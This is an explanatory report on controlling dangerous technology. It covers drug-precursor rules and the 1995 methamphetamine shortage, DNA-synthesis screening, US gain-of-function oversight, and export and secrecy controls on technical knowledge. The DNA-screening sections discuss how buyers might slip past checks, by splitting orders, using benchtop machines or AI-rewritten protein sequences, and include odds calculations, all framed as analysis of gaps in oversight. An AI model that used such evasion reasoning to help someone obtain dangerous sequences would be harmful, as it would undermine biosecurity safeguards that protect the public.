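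Article 12 of the 1988 United Nations convention against drug trafficking is the main rule on drug precursors. It sorts them into two tables and requires countries to monitor the trade, seize shipments if there is enough evidence that they are meant for illegal production, and make companies report suspicious orders. For chemicals in the stricter table, an importing country can ask to be notified of each shipment before it leaves, which gives its officials time to check that the buyer exists.

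### The methamphetamine shortage of 1995

The best evidence on what input controls can do comes from the United States. Methamphetamine producers there depended on ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, two decongestants that are hard to make outside a large factory. A 1988 law regulated them as bulk powder but not as tablets, so producers bought tablets. A 1993 law restricted ephedrine tablets and gave the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) more power over suppliers. In mid-1995 the agency shut down two companies that may have been supplying more than half of the precursors for the country's illegal methamphetamine.

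Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, used this sudden loss of supply as a natural experiment. They tracked the drug's price and purity, along with hospital, treatment and arrest records, from before the shutdown until well after it. A sharp break in mid-1995, when nothing else obvious had changed, would be evidence that the shutdown caused it.

| Measure | Change | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
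| Price | Tripled | Back to the old level within 4 months |
| Purity | Fell from 90 to 20 percent | Near the old level within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | Fell 50 percent | Near the old level within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related treatment admissions | Fell 35 percent | Near the old level within 18 months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Fell 50 percent | Near the old level within 18 months |

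Methamphetamine use among people under arrest fell by 55 percent, but Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial drop in property or violent crime. Judging by price alone, the shortage was over by the autumn, but hospital admissions took about as long to recover as purity did. If admissions rose in a straight line from half their old level back to normal over 18 months, the shutdown prevented about four and a half months' worth of them.

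Closing two companies had a large effect. Dobkin and Nicosia called it "quite possibly the DEA's greatest success" in disrupting the supply of a major drug, in a conclusion that Shostack quotes at length in *It's hard to change a market*. They attributed the success to the concentration of suppliers and doubted that it would carry over to cocaine or heroin, whose raw materials come from many sources.

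The study had no unaffected region for comparison because the shortage hit the whole country at once, and the thesis *Precursor to crime* notes that the data came from California alone. A later study, *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013), adds that the method shows the initial drop better than it explains the recovery, because other things in the drug market may have changed in the meantime. The 1995 shortage was also one of the largest and most abrupt that any developed country had seen in 40 years. Most enforcement is much milder, and a mild shortage may mainly affect casual users.

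### How producers adapted

Methamphetamine producers kept switching to products the law didn't cover. A 1996 act tightened the rules on larger sales of products containing the precursors but exempted blister packs. A 2000 act lowered the threshold but kept the exemption, so laboratories turned to boxes of cold medicine from ordinary shops. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states restricted those sales by limiting how much a customer could buy, and most also made shops ask for identification and keep the products out of customers' reach. A federal law then applied similar rules nationwide. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Methamphetamine*, it also limited imports of the precursors and directed the government to work with Mexico against smuggling.

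Because the states acted at different times, Dobkin and colleagues could compare those that already had the restrictions with those that didn't. The number of methamphetamine laboratories fell by 36 percent, but domestic production fell by only about 25 percent, since most of the laboratories that closed were small. The price did not rise, and neither workplace nor hospital drug tests showed any change in use. Apparently people bought methamphetamine from elsewhere, much of it from Mexico. The laws still did some good, because home laboratories poison their surroundings, but they inconvenienced people with colds and didn't reduce the harm from the drug itself.

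Requiring prescriptions for the medicines had much the same result. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker found that it could reduce the number of small laboratories, but found no effect on methamphetamine prices. Mexico severely restricted the decongestants in the late 2000s, and producers there switched to methods that do not need them. Brookings (2024) concludes that the controls seemed to disrupt the market briefly but may have spurred innovation. *Methamphetamine Use and Emergency Department Utilization* cites DEA data showing that American production fell by 56 percent between 2010 and 2015. But from 2007 to 2015 the price per pure gram fell from $152 to $66, and purity rose from 56 to 92 percent.

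Fentanyl, the synthetic opioid behind most American overdose deaths in recent years, is a harder case because it is so potent. Americans probably consume only a few metric tons of the pure drug a year, so its precursors are a tiny part of the chemical trade. After China banned fentanyl-type drugs as a class in 2019, traffickers largely stopped shipping the finished drug from China and sent precursors to Mexico instead. The United Nations added fentanyl precursors to the stricter table in 2017, 2022 and 2024, and producers responded each time by looking for related chemicals that were not yet on it. In November 2025 China began requiring licenses to export 13 drug precursors to the United States, Canada and Mexico.

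Some signs suggest that the fentanyl supply was interrupted before then. American overdose deaths fell by about a quarter in 2024, and fentanyl became weaker. In January 2026, a group of drug-policy researchers including Peter Reuter and Jonathan Caulkins argued in the journal *Science* that this was partly due to a supply shock, possibly because the Chinese government had acted against precursors. That would be much like what happened in 1995, but the evidence is weaker because nobody can identify a specific shutdown and its date, and wider use of the overdose antidote naloxone probably saved lives over the same period.

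In all these cases, a control worked only until producers found another source or method. For methamphetamine, that took months. Producers of nerve agents have fewer easy alternatives and no mass market to pay for the search, which may be why the chemical weapons lists have held up better, although a state that wants such weapons can still make them.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Biologists can type out a genetic sequence, send it to a company and receive the DNA in the mail. Suppliers can now make pieces long enough to assemble into whole viral genomes, so a customer might be able to obtain a dangerous virus without a sample of it. A supplier can prevent this by checking the customer's identity and comparing the order with a database of *sequences of concern*, stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. A DNA order contains the exact design of the product, so a supplier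 can learn more about its purpose than a chemical company can from an order for a drum of solvent.

Many large suppliers have screened voluntarily for years. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces the American rules from voluntary guidance in 2010, through industry standards that companies updated in 2017, to revised guidance in 2023. In April 2024 the White House issued a screening framework, and researchers with federal life-science funding were to buy DNA only from suppliers that followed it. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) explains that suppliers had to check every stretch of 200 nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA, but could choose their own screening software.

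Parts of the framework took effect on April 26, 2025. Nine days later, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which directed officials to revise or replace the framework and also restricted risky virus research. The replacement came 15 months late, on November 5, 2026. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, it will take full effect in October 2027.

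| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers covered | Those with federal life-science funding | The same |
| Length to screen | 200 nucleotides, with changes planned for October 2026 | 50 nucleotides or more |
| Proof of compliance | Suppliers vouch for themselves | The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) verifies the screening tools and tests suppliers |
| Suspicious orders | Suppliers report them | Screening tools' operators also report flagged orders directly to federal authorities |
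| Benchtop machines | Rules on their sale | The machine must also refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorized |

Suppliers must now keep records for at least eight years. A researcher who breaks the rules can immediately lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against their whole university. These penalties are serious but affect only people who want federal funding.

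### What screening can miss

A privately funded laboratory can still buy from a company that does not screen. Many suppliers serve both publicly and privately funded customers and may find it simpler to screen everyone, but those with only privately funded customers have little reason to pay for screening. Responsible companies lose business to careless ones, which helps explain why American DNA manufacturers want a law that covers the whole market. Their leaders and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed a June 2026 open letter asking for one, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Congress has bills in both chambers but has not passed either.

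Foreign suppliers are another problem. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that they may adopt screening to keep access to American customers, which would be quicker than negotiating a treaty. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, notes that the European Commission has also proposed rules.

It is hard to say how much coverage would be enough. The funder Sentinel Bio wants over 80 percent of suppliers to screen orders by 2030, and 90 percent to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If exactly 80 percent screen and 90 percent of those catch a given order, a buyer who picks a supplier at random succeeds 28 percent of the time. With five independent attempts and no consequences for failing, the chance of at least one success rises to 81 percent. Screening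 therefore depends heavily on suppliers reporting the orders they refuse, so that the FBI investigates a buyer after the first failed attempt. The targets also include keeping outsiders unsure which suppliers might let an order through.

Customers can also evade the check by splitting an order among suppliers. The biologist Kevin Esvelt raises this objection to the new 50-nucleotide minimum in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*. Shorter pieces are harder to recognize and to assemble, so the lower minimum makes evasion more difficult, but no single supplier can see what a customer has bought elsewhere.

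Benchtop synthesizers let a laboratory make its own DNA, so no supplier reviews the order. The 2026 policy handles this fairly well for new machines. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that many older ones are already in use, and the policy only encourages manufacturers to buy them back or offer trade-ins. The lithography machines that China bought before the export rules took effect pose much the same problem.

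AI threatens list-based screening because design software can rewrite a protein so that its sequence looks unfamiliar while its function may survive. A program that searches for known sequences may then miss it. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) reports tests of four screening programs on fragments of AI-rewritten versions of dangerous proteins, after developers had patched the programs against this kind of evasion. Two reliably detected fragments as short as 50 nucleotides, and upgrades improved the others. These results are encouraging for rewritten versions of known proteins but less so for proteins with no close relative on any list, and Horvitz calls for new screening methods. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes a Google DeepMind prototype that puts a hidden mark in AI-designed proteins, but such a mark can only identify designs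 from software that adds it.

NIST has to write the standards, maintain the list and test the suppliers, but 王 reports that the government has not fully funded the work, and Drew Endy of Stanford says future funding is uncertain. Even if NIST does all this, scientists can alter DNA in many ways without ordering it, Gronvall notes. Those methods generally take more skill than ordering DNA, so screening should do more to stop a novice than a trained virologist. Screening will probably become less useful as equipment and AI assistance make the alternatives easier. Gronvall wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help against natural outbreaks.

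## Oversight of gain-of-function research

American policy on *gain-of-function research* regulates an activity, namely what a laboratory may do with pathogens it already has, whereas DNA screening limits what it can buy. A gain of function is any genetic change that gives an organism a new or stronger ability. Such changes happen constantly in nature, and biologists make harmless ones every day. The dispute is over the small part of this work that makes a pathogen more dangerous, for example by helping it spread or escape a vaccine. The ultimate harm is a pandemic started by a laboratory accident or by someone who misuses the results.

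### The bird flu studies

In 2011 two research teams announced that they had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, whose airways resemble those of humans. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin. H5N1 rarely infected people and did not spread easily among them, but about 60 percent of known human cases had been fatal. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) compares this with an estimated 1.1 percent for COVID-19 in the United States. The true rate for H5N1 was probably lower, because doctors tend to miss mild cases.

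Both teams had submitted papers to leading journals. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, recommended publishing the general findings without the details that would let others repeat the work. In March 2012, after reading revised papers and hearing more about the results and their possible use in tracking the virus, the board voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's. Nobody had found a workable way to give the details only to the scientists and health officials who needed them. Fouchier had to get an export license from the Dutch government before he could submit his final version. Both papers came out that year.

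The board became involved only after the experiments were over, when the only decision left was what to publish. According to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*, flu researchers gave everyone more time by voluntarily pausing this kind of work until January 2013. During the pause, in March 2012, the US government issued a policy on *dual-use research of concern*, meaning legitimate research whose results someone could directly misuse. Officials could require a plan to reduce the risks and, if that was not enough, classify the research or end its funding, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

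The policy applied to 15 pathogens and toxins. A second part, in 2014, required scientists to tell their employers if a project raised concerns, and universities to pass those concerns on to the government or risk losing federal money. Medical Xpress (2014) reported that officials had recently checked a few hundred projects on the 15 agents and found only a handful that needed special attention.

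### From a pause to a review group

Two accidents in 2014 reduced public trust in laboratories, though neither involved gain-of-function research. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent another laboratory live anthrax bacteria that they thought were dead, and researchers found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in a cold room at the Food and Drug Administration. That October the government paused funding for research that it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful. NIH identified 21 affected projects, according to *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

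The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) introduced a review framework. NIH and the department's other funding agencies had to refer a proposal for extra review if they "reasonably anticipated" that it would create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. A group of officials then considered whether the benefits justified the risks, whether a safer method could answer the same question, and whether the laboratory could do the work securely. The group's advice did not bind the funding agency. The framework did not cover unmodified natural pathogens, surveillance or vaccine production, and no other department set up a comparable process.

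The review group had considered only three projects by September 2022, and GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) counts only four referrals by July 2025. Researchers changed three of the projects to make them acceptable, and the fourth received no funding. Over roughly the same period, NIH supported 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year on the agents that the dual-use policy covered. Most of these probably weren't meant to make anything more dangerous, so the gap doesn't prove evasion. But nobody outside the agencies could check for evasion, because the framework never explained how likely a result had to be to count as "reasonably" anticipated. One expert told GAO that the phrase could mean anything from more likely than not to certain. The department also kept the reviewers' names and qualifications secret, partly because staff had received threats.

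NIH-funded work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology shows how much oversight depended on the wording of the rules. Scientists there had combined parts of different bat coronaviruses. Critics say both the pause and the framework should have covered this work, but NIH reportedly concluded that neither did. Defenders of NIH's conclusion point out that the original virus could already infect human cells, so they think the altered versions had not become more transmissible.

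In May 2024 the White House merged the dual-use rules and the framework into one policy that covered many more pathogens. The new policy applied to any experiment that might produce a pandemic threat, whatever the starting pathogen, whereas the 2017 framework had applied to pathogens already likely to cause a pandemic. It was still narrower than a proposal from the previous year, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a long-standing critic of government policy on this research, gave the new rules an A minus in an interview with Zimmer and Mueller (2024) of The New York Times, but complained that the public would still learn little about the projects under review.

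The 2024 policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. A day earlier, Executive Order 14292, the same order that reopened the DNA screening framework, gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy. *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) notes that universities had already prepared to comply with the 2024 policy. Within two days of the order, NIH stopped accepting applications for "dangerous" gain-of-function research, and in June it suspended existing projects. The replacement policy was more than ten months late.

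### The 2026 policy, step by step

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated July 20. The White House released it on July 28, according to Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, who describes it as a move from a limited list of pathogens to an approach based on the consequences of research. It bans federal funding for any work with a biological agent that seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

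1. making the agent more harmful, which includes creating *mirror organisms*, whose molecules are mirror images of those in natural life
2. weakening immunity to the agent or the effect of a vaccine
3. making it resistant to useful treatments, or harder to detect
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disperse
5. changing which hosts or tissues it can infect
6. making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to it
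7. creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

The ban applies only to research that matches an outcome on this list and could cause "significant negative societal consequences", meaning substantial damage to public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. One of the examples is a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system. Making a mild plant disease resistant to one treatment would match the third outcome, but the ban would apply only if the resulting losses could be large.

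Research that might cross this line counts as "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research and can receive funding after a review. To qualify as "potential", the outcome must have a "non-trivial likelihood" in the view of experts, which excludes results that are possible but highly unlikely. Neither this threshold nor "substantial risk" is defined numerically, so a study with a 10 percent chance of producing a dangerous strain could fall on either side.

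Before applying for federal money, the *principal investigator*, the scientist who leads a project, must decide whether the work fits either definition and attest to the answer in writing. A university official certifies the application. The policy also requires funding contracts to make compliance a condition that matters to payment, using wording from the False Claims Act, the main law against defrauding the federal government. A false statement could therefore lead to a fraud case as well as a lost grant.

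If the work may qualify, the investigator and an institutional review committee prepare a first analysis of its risks and benefits. The committee needs at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflicts of interest. If an agency is seriously considering the proposal, the investigator and committee must then write a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risks, including changes to the experiment that would keep it outside the banned category. The agency checks the investigator's judgment and can flag a project that the university did not.

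The file then goes to a single independent board, which covers the whole government and includes specialists in microbiology, medicine, ethics, security and law enforcement. The board should give its recommendation within 90 days "to the extent practicable", or within 30 days for urgent requests related to a declared emergency or national security. The funding agency makes the final decision.

After approval, the university committee must check the project at least once a year. If at any point the work may meet the definition of dangerous research, the investigator must stop immediately and notify the university and the agency within 24 hours. Those who fail to recognize or report such work face the same penalties as under the DNA screening policy, including a ban of up to five years on federal life-science funding. Each year, the board may also audit up to 25 percent of negative attestations,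 in which investigators state that their work is not covered.

A quarter is a large share by the standards of research oversight. If a scientist filed one false attestation a year for five years, and the board checked a random quarter of all attestations and recognized every false one, the scientist would have a 0.75⁵, or 24 percent, chance of never being caught. The risk of being caught is probably enough to deter anyone whose career depends on grants. But 25 percent is the maximum share, and the board has no minimum.

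The transition has been slow. The board was due by October 18 and the agencies' detailed guidance by November 17, though another passage of the policy allows 180 days for the guidance. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the projects suspended until both are in place.

### What the policy does not cover

All of these duties are conditions of federal funding. Universities that take any federal money for life sciences must evaluate their privately funded work too, and report risky projects to the government every year. Institutions that take none are only "strongly encouraged" to do the same, and warned that ignoring this advice could hurt a future funding application. According to the policy's first footnote, stopping all such research in the United States would require legislation.

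Most purely computational research is also still allowed. Scientists may model pathogens and even design new ones on a computer, unless the work involves a foreign country, institution or person that the government considers a security concern. The rules start to apply when a funding proposal includes plans to make the design in a laboratory. There is a good argument for this exemption. Critics of gain-of-function experiments often recommend computer modeling as a safer substitute, so banning it too would be hard to defend on safety grounds.

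But a researcher can send a design file to a laboratory with no federal funding. The remaining checks there include the screening of DNA orders and laws on possessing certain pathogens. The exemption is therefore safe only to the extent that those controls work and that turning a design into a living agent stays difficult. The policy sets up a group of officials to monitor developments where biology and artificial intelligence overlap, but gives them no power to restrict computational work.

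### The argument over risks and benefits

The case against this research rests on a small chance of an enormous loss. Suppose a project has one chance in 10,000 per year of starting a pandemic that kills 10 million people. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year, which few experiments could justify. If the chance is one in a billion, the expected toll is 0.01 deaths a year, and almost any useful finding would justify that risk. Nobody has the data to choose confidently between such probabilities. The Congressional Research Service points out that no single office collects reports of laboratory accidents and that some accidents are never reported outside the institution where they happened.

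Defenders reply that there is no confirmed case of harm. None of the publications in GAO's 2026 review identified an outbreak or illness definitely caused by gain-of-function research of concern. The origin of COVID-19 remains disputed. One of the eight experts GAO interviewed blamed such research "beyond a reasonable doubt", while another thought both a laboratory accident and natural spread from animals were plausible. The lack of confirmed harm is also limited evidence of safety, because the number of projects is small. If 20 projects had run for ten years without an accident, the usual statistical test would still not rule out a risk of about 1.5 percent per project per year.

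The benefits are just as hard to measure. Supporters argue that the same kinds of mutations arise in nature whether or not labs study them. H5N1 has reached American dairy cattle, and by December 2025 the CDC had confirmed 41 human cases linked to commercial herds since 2024. Scientists who study the spread look for genetic changes that might help the virus pass between people, and the ferret studies gave them some idea of which changes matter. Supporters say this knowledge also helps officials choose which vaccines to prepare.

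Seven of the eight experts agreed that the research had advanced knowledge of pathogens, but they split four to four on whether it had helped produce vaccines or treatments. One skeptic said that developers respond to threats found in nature, and that nobody can know whether a laboratory strain will ever appear in nature. Supporters answer that basic findings can take years to become useful, and that only an experiment can prove that a wild virus could become a pandemic threat. Part of the disagreement is over which research to count. One expert cited quickly producing the COVID-19 virus in cell culture to test a vaccine, which is very different from giving bird flu a new route of transmission. There is fairly good evidence that the research produced useful knowledge, but only weak evidence linking the most dangerous experiments to any particular vaccine.

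People who agree about the risk can still object to the 2026 policy. Lipsitch, now at Stanford, has argued for stricter controls for years, yet in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* he says the policy could be too permissive or too restrictive, depending on how officials apply it. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) complains that the distinction between "dangerous" and "potential" research is ambiguous and that the penalties are high. It also expects the bans to weaken preparations for future outbreaks. A cautious university that is unsure how a project would be classified might drop it.

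The administration responds that the policy does not prohibit the development of essential medical products or countermeasures. According to a footnote, reviewers should weigh any contribution to countermeasures against the possible damage. But the policy does not explain whether a large enough benefit can take a study out of the banned category, so the response is less reassuring to vaccine researchers than it could be.

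The 2025 suspensions give the critics some support. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on scientists' reactions, counts 40 suspended projects, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic. Drug-resistant tuberculosis is dangerous enough to justify care, but a rule meant for pandemic viruses that mostly stopped other work would prevent little harm relative to the value lost.

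ASM's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, would rather spend money on safer facilities and training, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. That would reduce accidents but do little about deliberate misuse of the results. In August, NIH (2026) also proposed extending its laboratory safety rules from work with altered genetic material to all biological hazards, while relaxing them for low-risk research.

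When the executive order came out, Segal also warned that strict rules would encourage researchers to move to places with weaker ones. Biosafety Now's *Sun goes down on dangerous Gain of Folly research* replies that NIH has been the world's largest funder of this work, so a scientist who leaves the country loses that funding. This is a reasonable answer for academics in the short run, but it would not hold for a government or company willing to fund its own research.

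### Problems with regulating an expected result

A reviewer of gain-of-function research has to predict the result of an experiment, which scientists are doing because they don't know the result. This is different from weighing uranium or checking a machine against a data sheet, as inspectors and customs officers can do. In 2001, Australian researchers who were trying to develop a contraceptive for mice reported that they had accidentally made a mousepox virus that could kill vaccinated animals, which raised fears that someone might do the same with smallpox. Before the experiment, an honest investigator could have attested that such a result was unlikely.

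The 24-hour rule is meant to deal with unexpected results, but it applies only after the dangerous agent exists. It can prevent further work and perhaps a release. It could also discourage scientists from testing a strange result thoroughly, since a laboratory has nothing to report if it never finds out what it has made. The penalty for failing to *recognize* a dangerous result is presumably meant to counter this incentive, though it will be difficult to prove that somebody should have noticed.

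Judging each project separately also hides the total risk. If 20 projects each have a 5 percent chance of producing a dangerous strain, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. Reviewers might reasonably consider each project acceptable, and the policy doesn't require the board to consider their combined risk.

Every version of the rules since 2014 has had investigators make the first judgment about their own work. Andrew Hebbeler, then a White House science official, explained to Medical Xpress that scientists know their research best and that concerns may arise after the government's review. Investigators also have the most to lose from judging that their work needs review, which now means a long process and possibly no grant. The 2026 policy improves on earlier ones by adding audits and sending difficult cases to a board outside the funding agency. However, the board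 can study only what investigators have written down, and some of their judgments will be honest mistakes that look the same as evasive ones.

A list of pathogens avoids much of this guesswork, because anyone can check whether a name is on it. The Federal Select Agent Program uses such a list. It has a firm basis in law and covers private laboratories, and in 2023 it had 226 registered institutions and 8,599 registered people. But the list changes slowly, and adding a new pathogen can hinder the response to an outbreak. When COVID-19 appeared, officials told GAO that listing the virus would have burdened hospitals and testing centers with inspections and paperwork, and the law allowed them to waive those requirements for at most 60 days. In November 2021 HHS listed only certain laboratory combinations of the virus with the one that caused the 2003 SARS outbreak. The 2026 policy covers every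 biological agent, so it has no list to keep current, but its boundaries are vague, which ASM objects to.

Private and foreign laboratories remain the largest gap in oversight. The consulting firm Gryphon Scientific estimated in 2023 that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector. The policy bans federal funding for work in countries of concern and requires other foreign laboratories to meet American safety standards, but these rules affect only laboratories that want American grants. Bills in the Senate and House would give reviewers more independence by creating a security board with the final say over federal funding for risky life-science proposals. A company paying for its own experiments would still not need the board's approval.

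## Controls on technical knowledge through export law and secrecy

Rules on gain-of-function research govern what scientists do in the laboratory. Governments have tried to control who may learn of dangerous results mainly through export law and secrecy. Both approaches treat information much as other laws treat dangerous materials, but information can be in many places at once, and nobody can take it back once it has been shared.

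### When telling someone counts as an export

Two sets of American rules control technical knowledge. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover weapons and the *technical data* needed to design, make or operate them. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover dual-use goods and the related *technology*, meaning the information needed to develop, produce or use them. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) explains that the EAR let companies share a good deal with allied countries without a license. ITAR requires government approval for almost any transfer of technical data to a foreigner.

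A *deemed export* is the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country, which US law treats as an export to that person's home country. An American who explains a controlled process to a Canadian in Manhattan has exported it to Canada. Permanent residents of the United States do not count as foreign nationals. The rules for dual-use technology and the rules for arms differ on which home country counts. According to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, the dual-use rules use a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, while the arms rules consider every citizenship the person has ever held. If an engineer left Iran as a child and became a Canadian citizen, the Commerce Department would treat the engineer as Canadian under the dual-use rules, and the State Department would treat the engineer as both Canadian and Iranian under the arms rules.

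Science depends on exceptions to these rules. Anyone may share information that is already public, such as a journal article, and researchers may share the results of *fundamental research*, the kind that scientists ordinarily publish. The second exception grew out of a dispute in the early 1980s, when officials feared that Soviet scientists were learning too much from American universities. In August 1982, more than a hundred papers were withdrawn from an optics conference in San Diego because the Defense Department objected. A National Academy of Sciences panel concluded that year that open academic research accounted for little of the technology the Soviet Union was acquiring. President Reagan settled the matter in 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which keeps the products of fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If officials think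 certain research is too dangerous to publish, they are supposed to classify it.

A project keeps the exception only while it stays open. Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, warns researchers that they lose it if they let a sponsor approve their publications or agree to limit the team by citizenship. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* says that intending to publish is enough, even if no journal accepts the paper. A company that keeps its methods secret therefore cannot rely on either exception, though it generally needs a license only if the methods relate to something on a control list.

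### A doctoral student and a milling machine

Suppose a Chinese doctoral student joins an American engineering laboratory that studies metal cutting. The laboratory owns a five-axis milling machine accurate enough to be on the dual-use control list.

| What happens | License? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| She takes a course on machine tools from the university catalog | No | The rules exclude ordinary teaching |
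| She runs the machine to cut test pieces | Usually not | "Use" technology has to cover installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing as well as operation |
| Her supervisor shows her the manufacturer's confidential design drawings | Yes | They contain unpublished technology for producing the machine |
| She writes up her cutting experiments for a journal | No | The results are fundamental research |
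| A sponsor gains the right to block her paper | Possibly | The results lose the exception, so a license depends on what they contain |
| She mails a controlled spare part to a laboratory in China | Yes | The exception covers information, not goods |

Showing a Chinese student the drawings for a controlled part requires an export license, just as mailing the part to China does, even if the drawings never leave the building. The license is required even if she is free to publish all the resulting research, because the exception for fundamental research does not cover controlled technology that researchers use in their work, as SLAC's *Fundamental Research* explains. A Canadian student could read the same drawings without a license.

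Customs officers don't see this kind of export, so the system relies on universities to identify it and on occasional prosecutions to make them careful. In 2008 a jury convicted John Reece Roth, a retired University of Tennessee professor, of letting Chinese and Iranian graduate students work with technical data from an Air Force drone project. He received a four-year prison sentence.

### Secrets that private citizens can discover

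Export law mostly exempts published information, but American law on nuclear weapons is stricter. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about designing nuclear weapons or producing fissile material is *restricted data* unless the government declassifies it. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because it is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government.

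The main test of this idea came in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, had worked out the principle of the hydrogen bomb from unclassified literature, interviews and tours of weapons plants. *The Progressive*, a small magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish his article, and the government sued. In March a federal judge, Robert Warren, issued an injunction, reasoning that a delay would harm the magazine far less than wrongly allowing publication might harm everyone else. Meanwhile, a researcher for the defense found reports on thermonuclear weapons, declassified by mistake, on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library.

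In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter from the computer programmer Charles Hansen that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case the next day, and the article appeared in November. The injunction had delayed publication by about six months and made an obscure article famous. No appeals court ruled on whether the government can treat an idea as secret when a citizen puts it together from public sources. The article probably did little harm, since anyone who wanted to use it needed a working fission bomb first.

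Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office shows sensitive applications to defense agencies, which can have it order the inventor not to disclose the invention or patent it abroad. Orders last a year and are renewable, and more than 5,000 have been in force at once in recent years. The inventor can claim compensation. In 1978 two inventors of encryption devices, one a professor and the other working on a voice scrambler, received secrecy orders. Both went to the press, and the government withdrew the orders within months. The law applies only to people who seek patents, so an inventor can avoid review by keeping the invention a trade secret.

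### Encryption source code

Disputes over encryption exports gave the courts a chance to consider whether a computer program is a machine or a piece of writing. Until the end of 1996, the United States classed strong encryption software as a munition. Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department in 1994 whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook with source code printed in the back. Officials said he could export the book but not a floppy disk containing the same code.

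Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it with an explanatory paper. The State Department told him he needed a license, so he sued in 1995. In 1996 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled that source code is speech and that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional *prior restraint*, a requirement to get permission before publication. The Clinton administration moved civilian encryption to the Commerce Department's list at the end of that year but kept the license requirement. An appeals panel sided with Bernstein in 1999, but the full court withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case. In January 2000, before the rehearing, the government largely freed published source code from licensing.

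*Bernstein* is therefore a weaker precedent than its reputation suggests. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it left open whether the government could justify controlling it. The government still applies export controls to some files, such as certain machine-ready gun files, even after someone posts them online.

The controls on encryption were also failing for practical reasons. American companies usually had to limit their export products to 40-bit keys, which have about 1.1 trillion possible values. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, another Berkeley student, used a network of ordinary workstations to find a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. Foreign companies sold stronger products, so the controls made American companies lose business without keeping strong encryption from foreign buyers. The weak export versions remained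 in internet software long after the rules changed. In 2015 security researchers showed that attackers could trick many websites and browsers into using them, which put American users at risk too.

### The Dutch license for a bird flu paper

In 2012, the Dutch government told Ron Fouchier that sending the final version of his H5N1 paper to *Science* would count as an export. European dual-use rules listed the virus and the technology for producing it. They exempted "basic scientific research", but only if it was not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim. Fouchier applied for an export license under protest and received it in late April.

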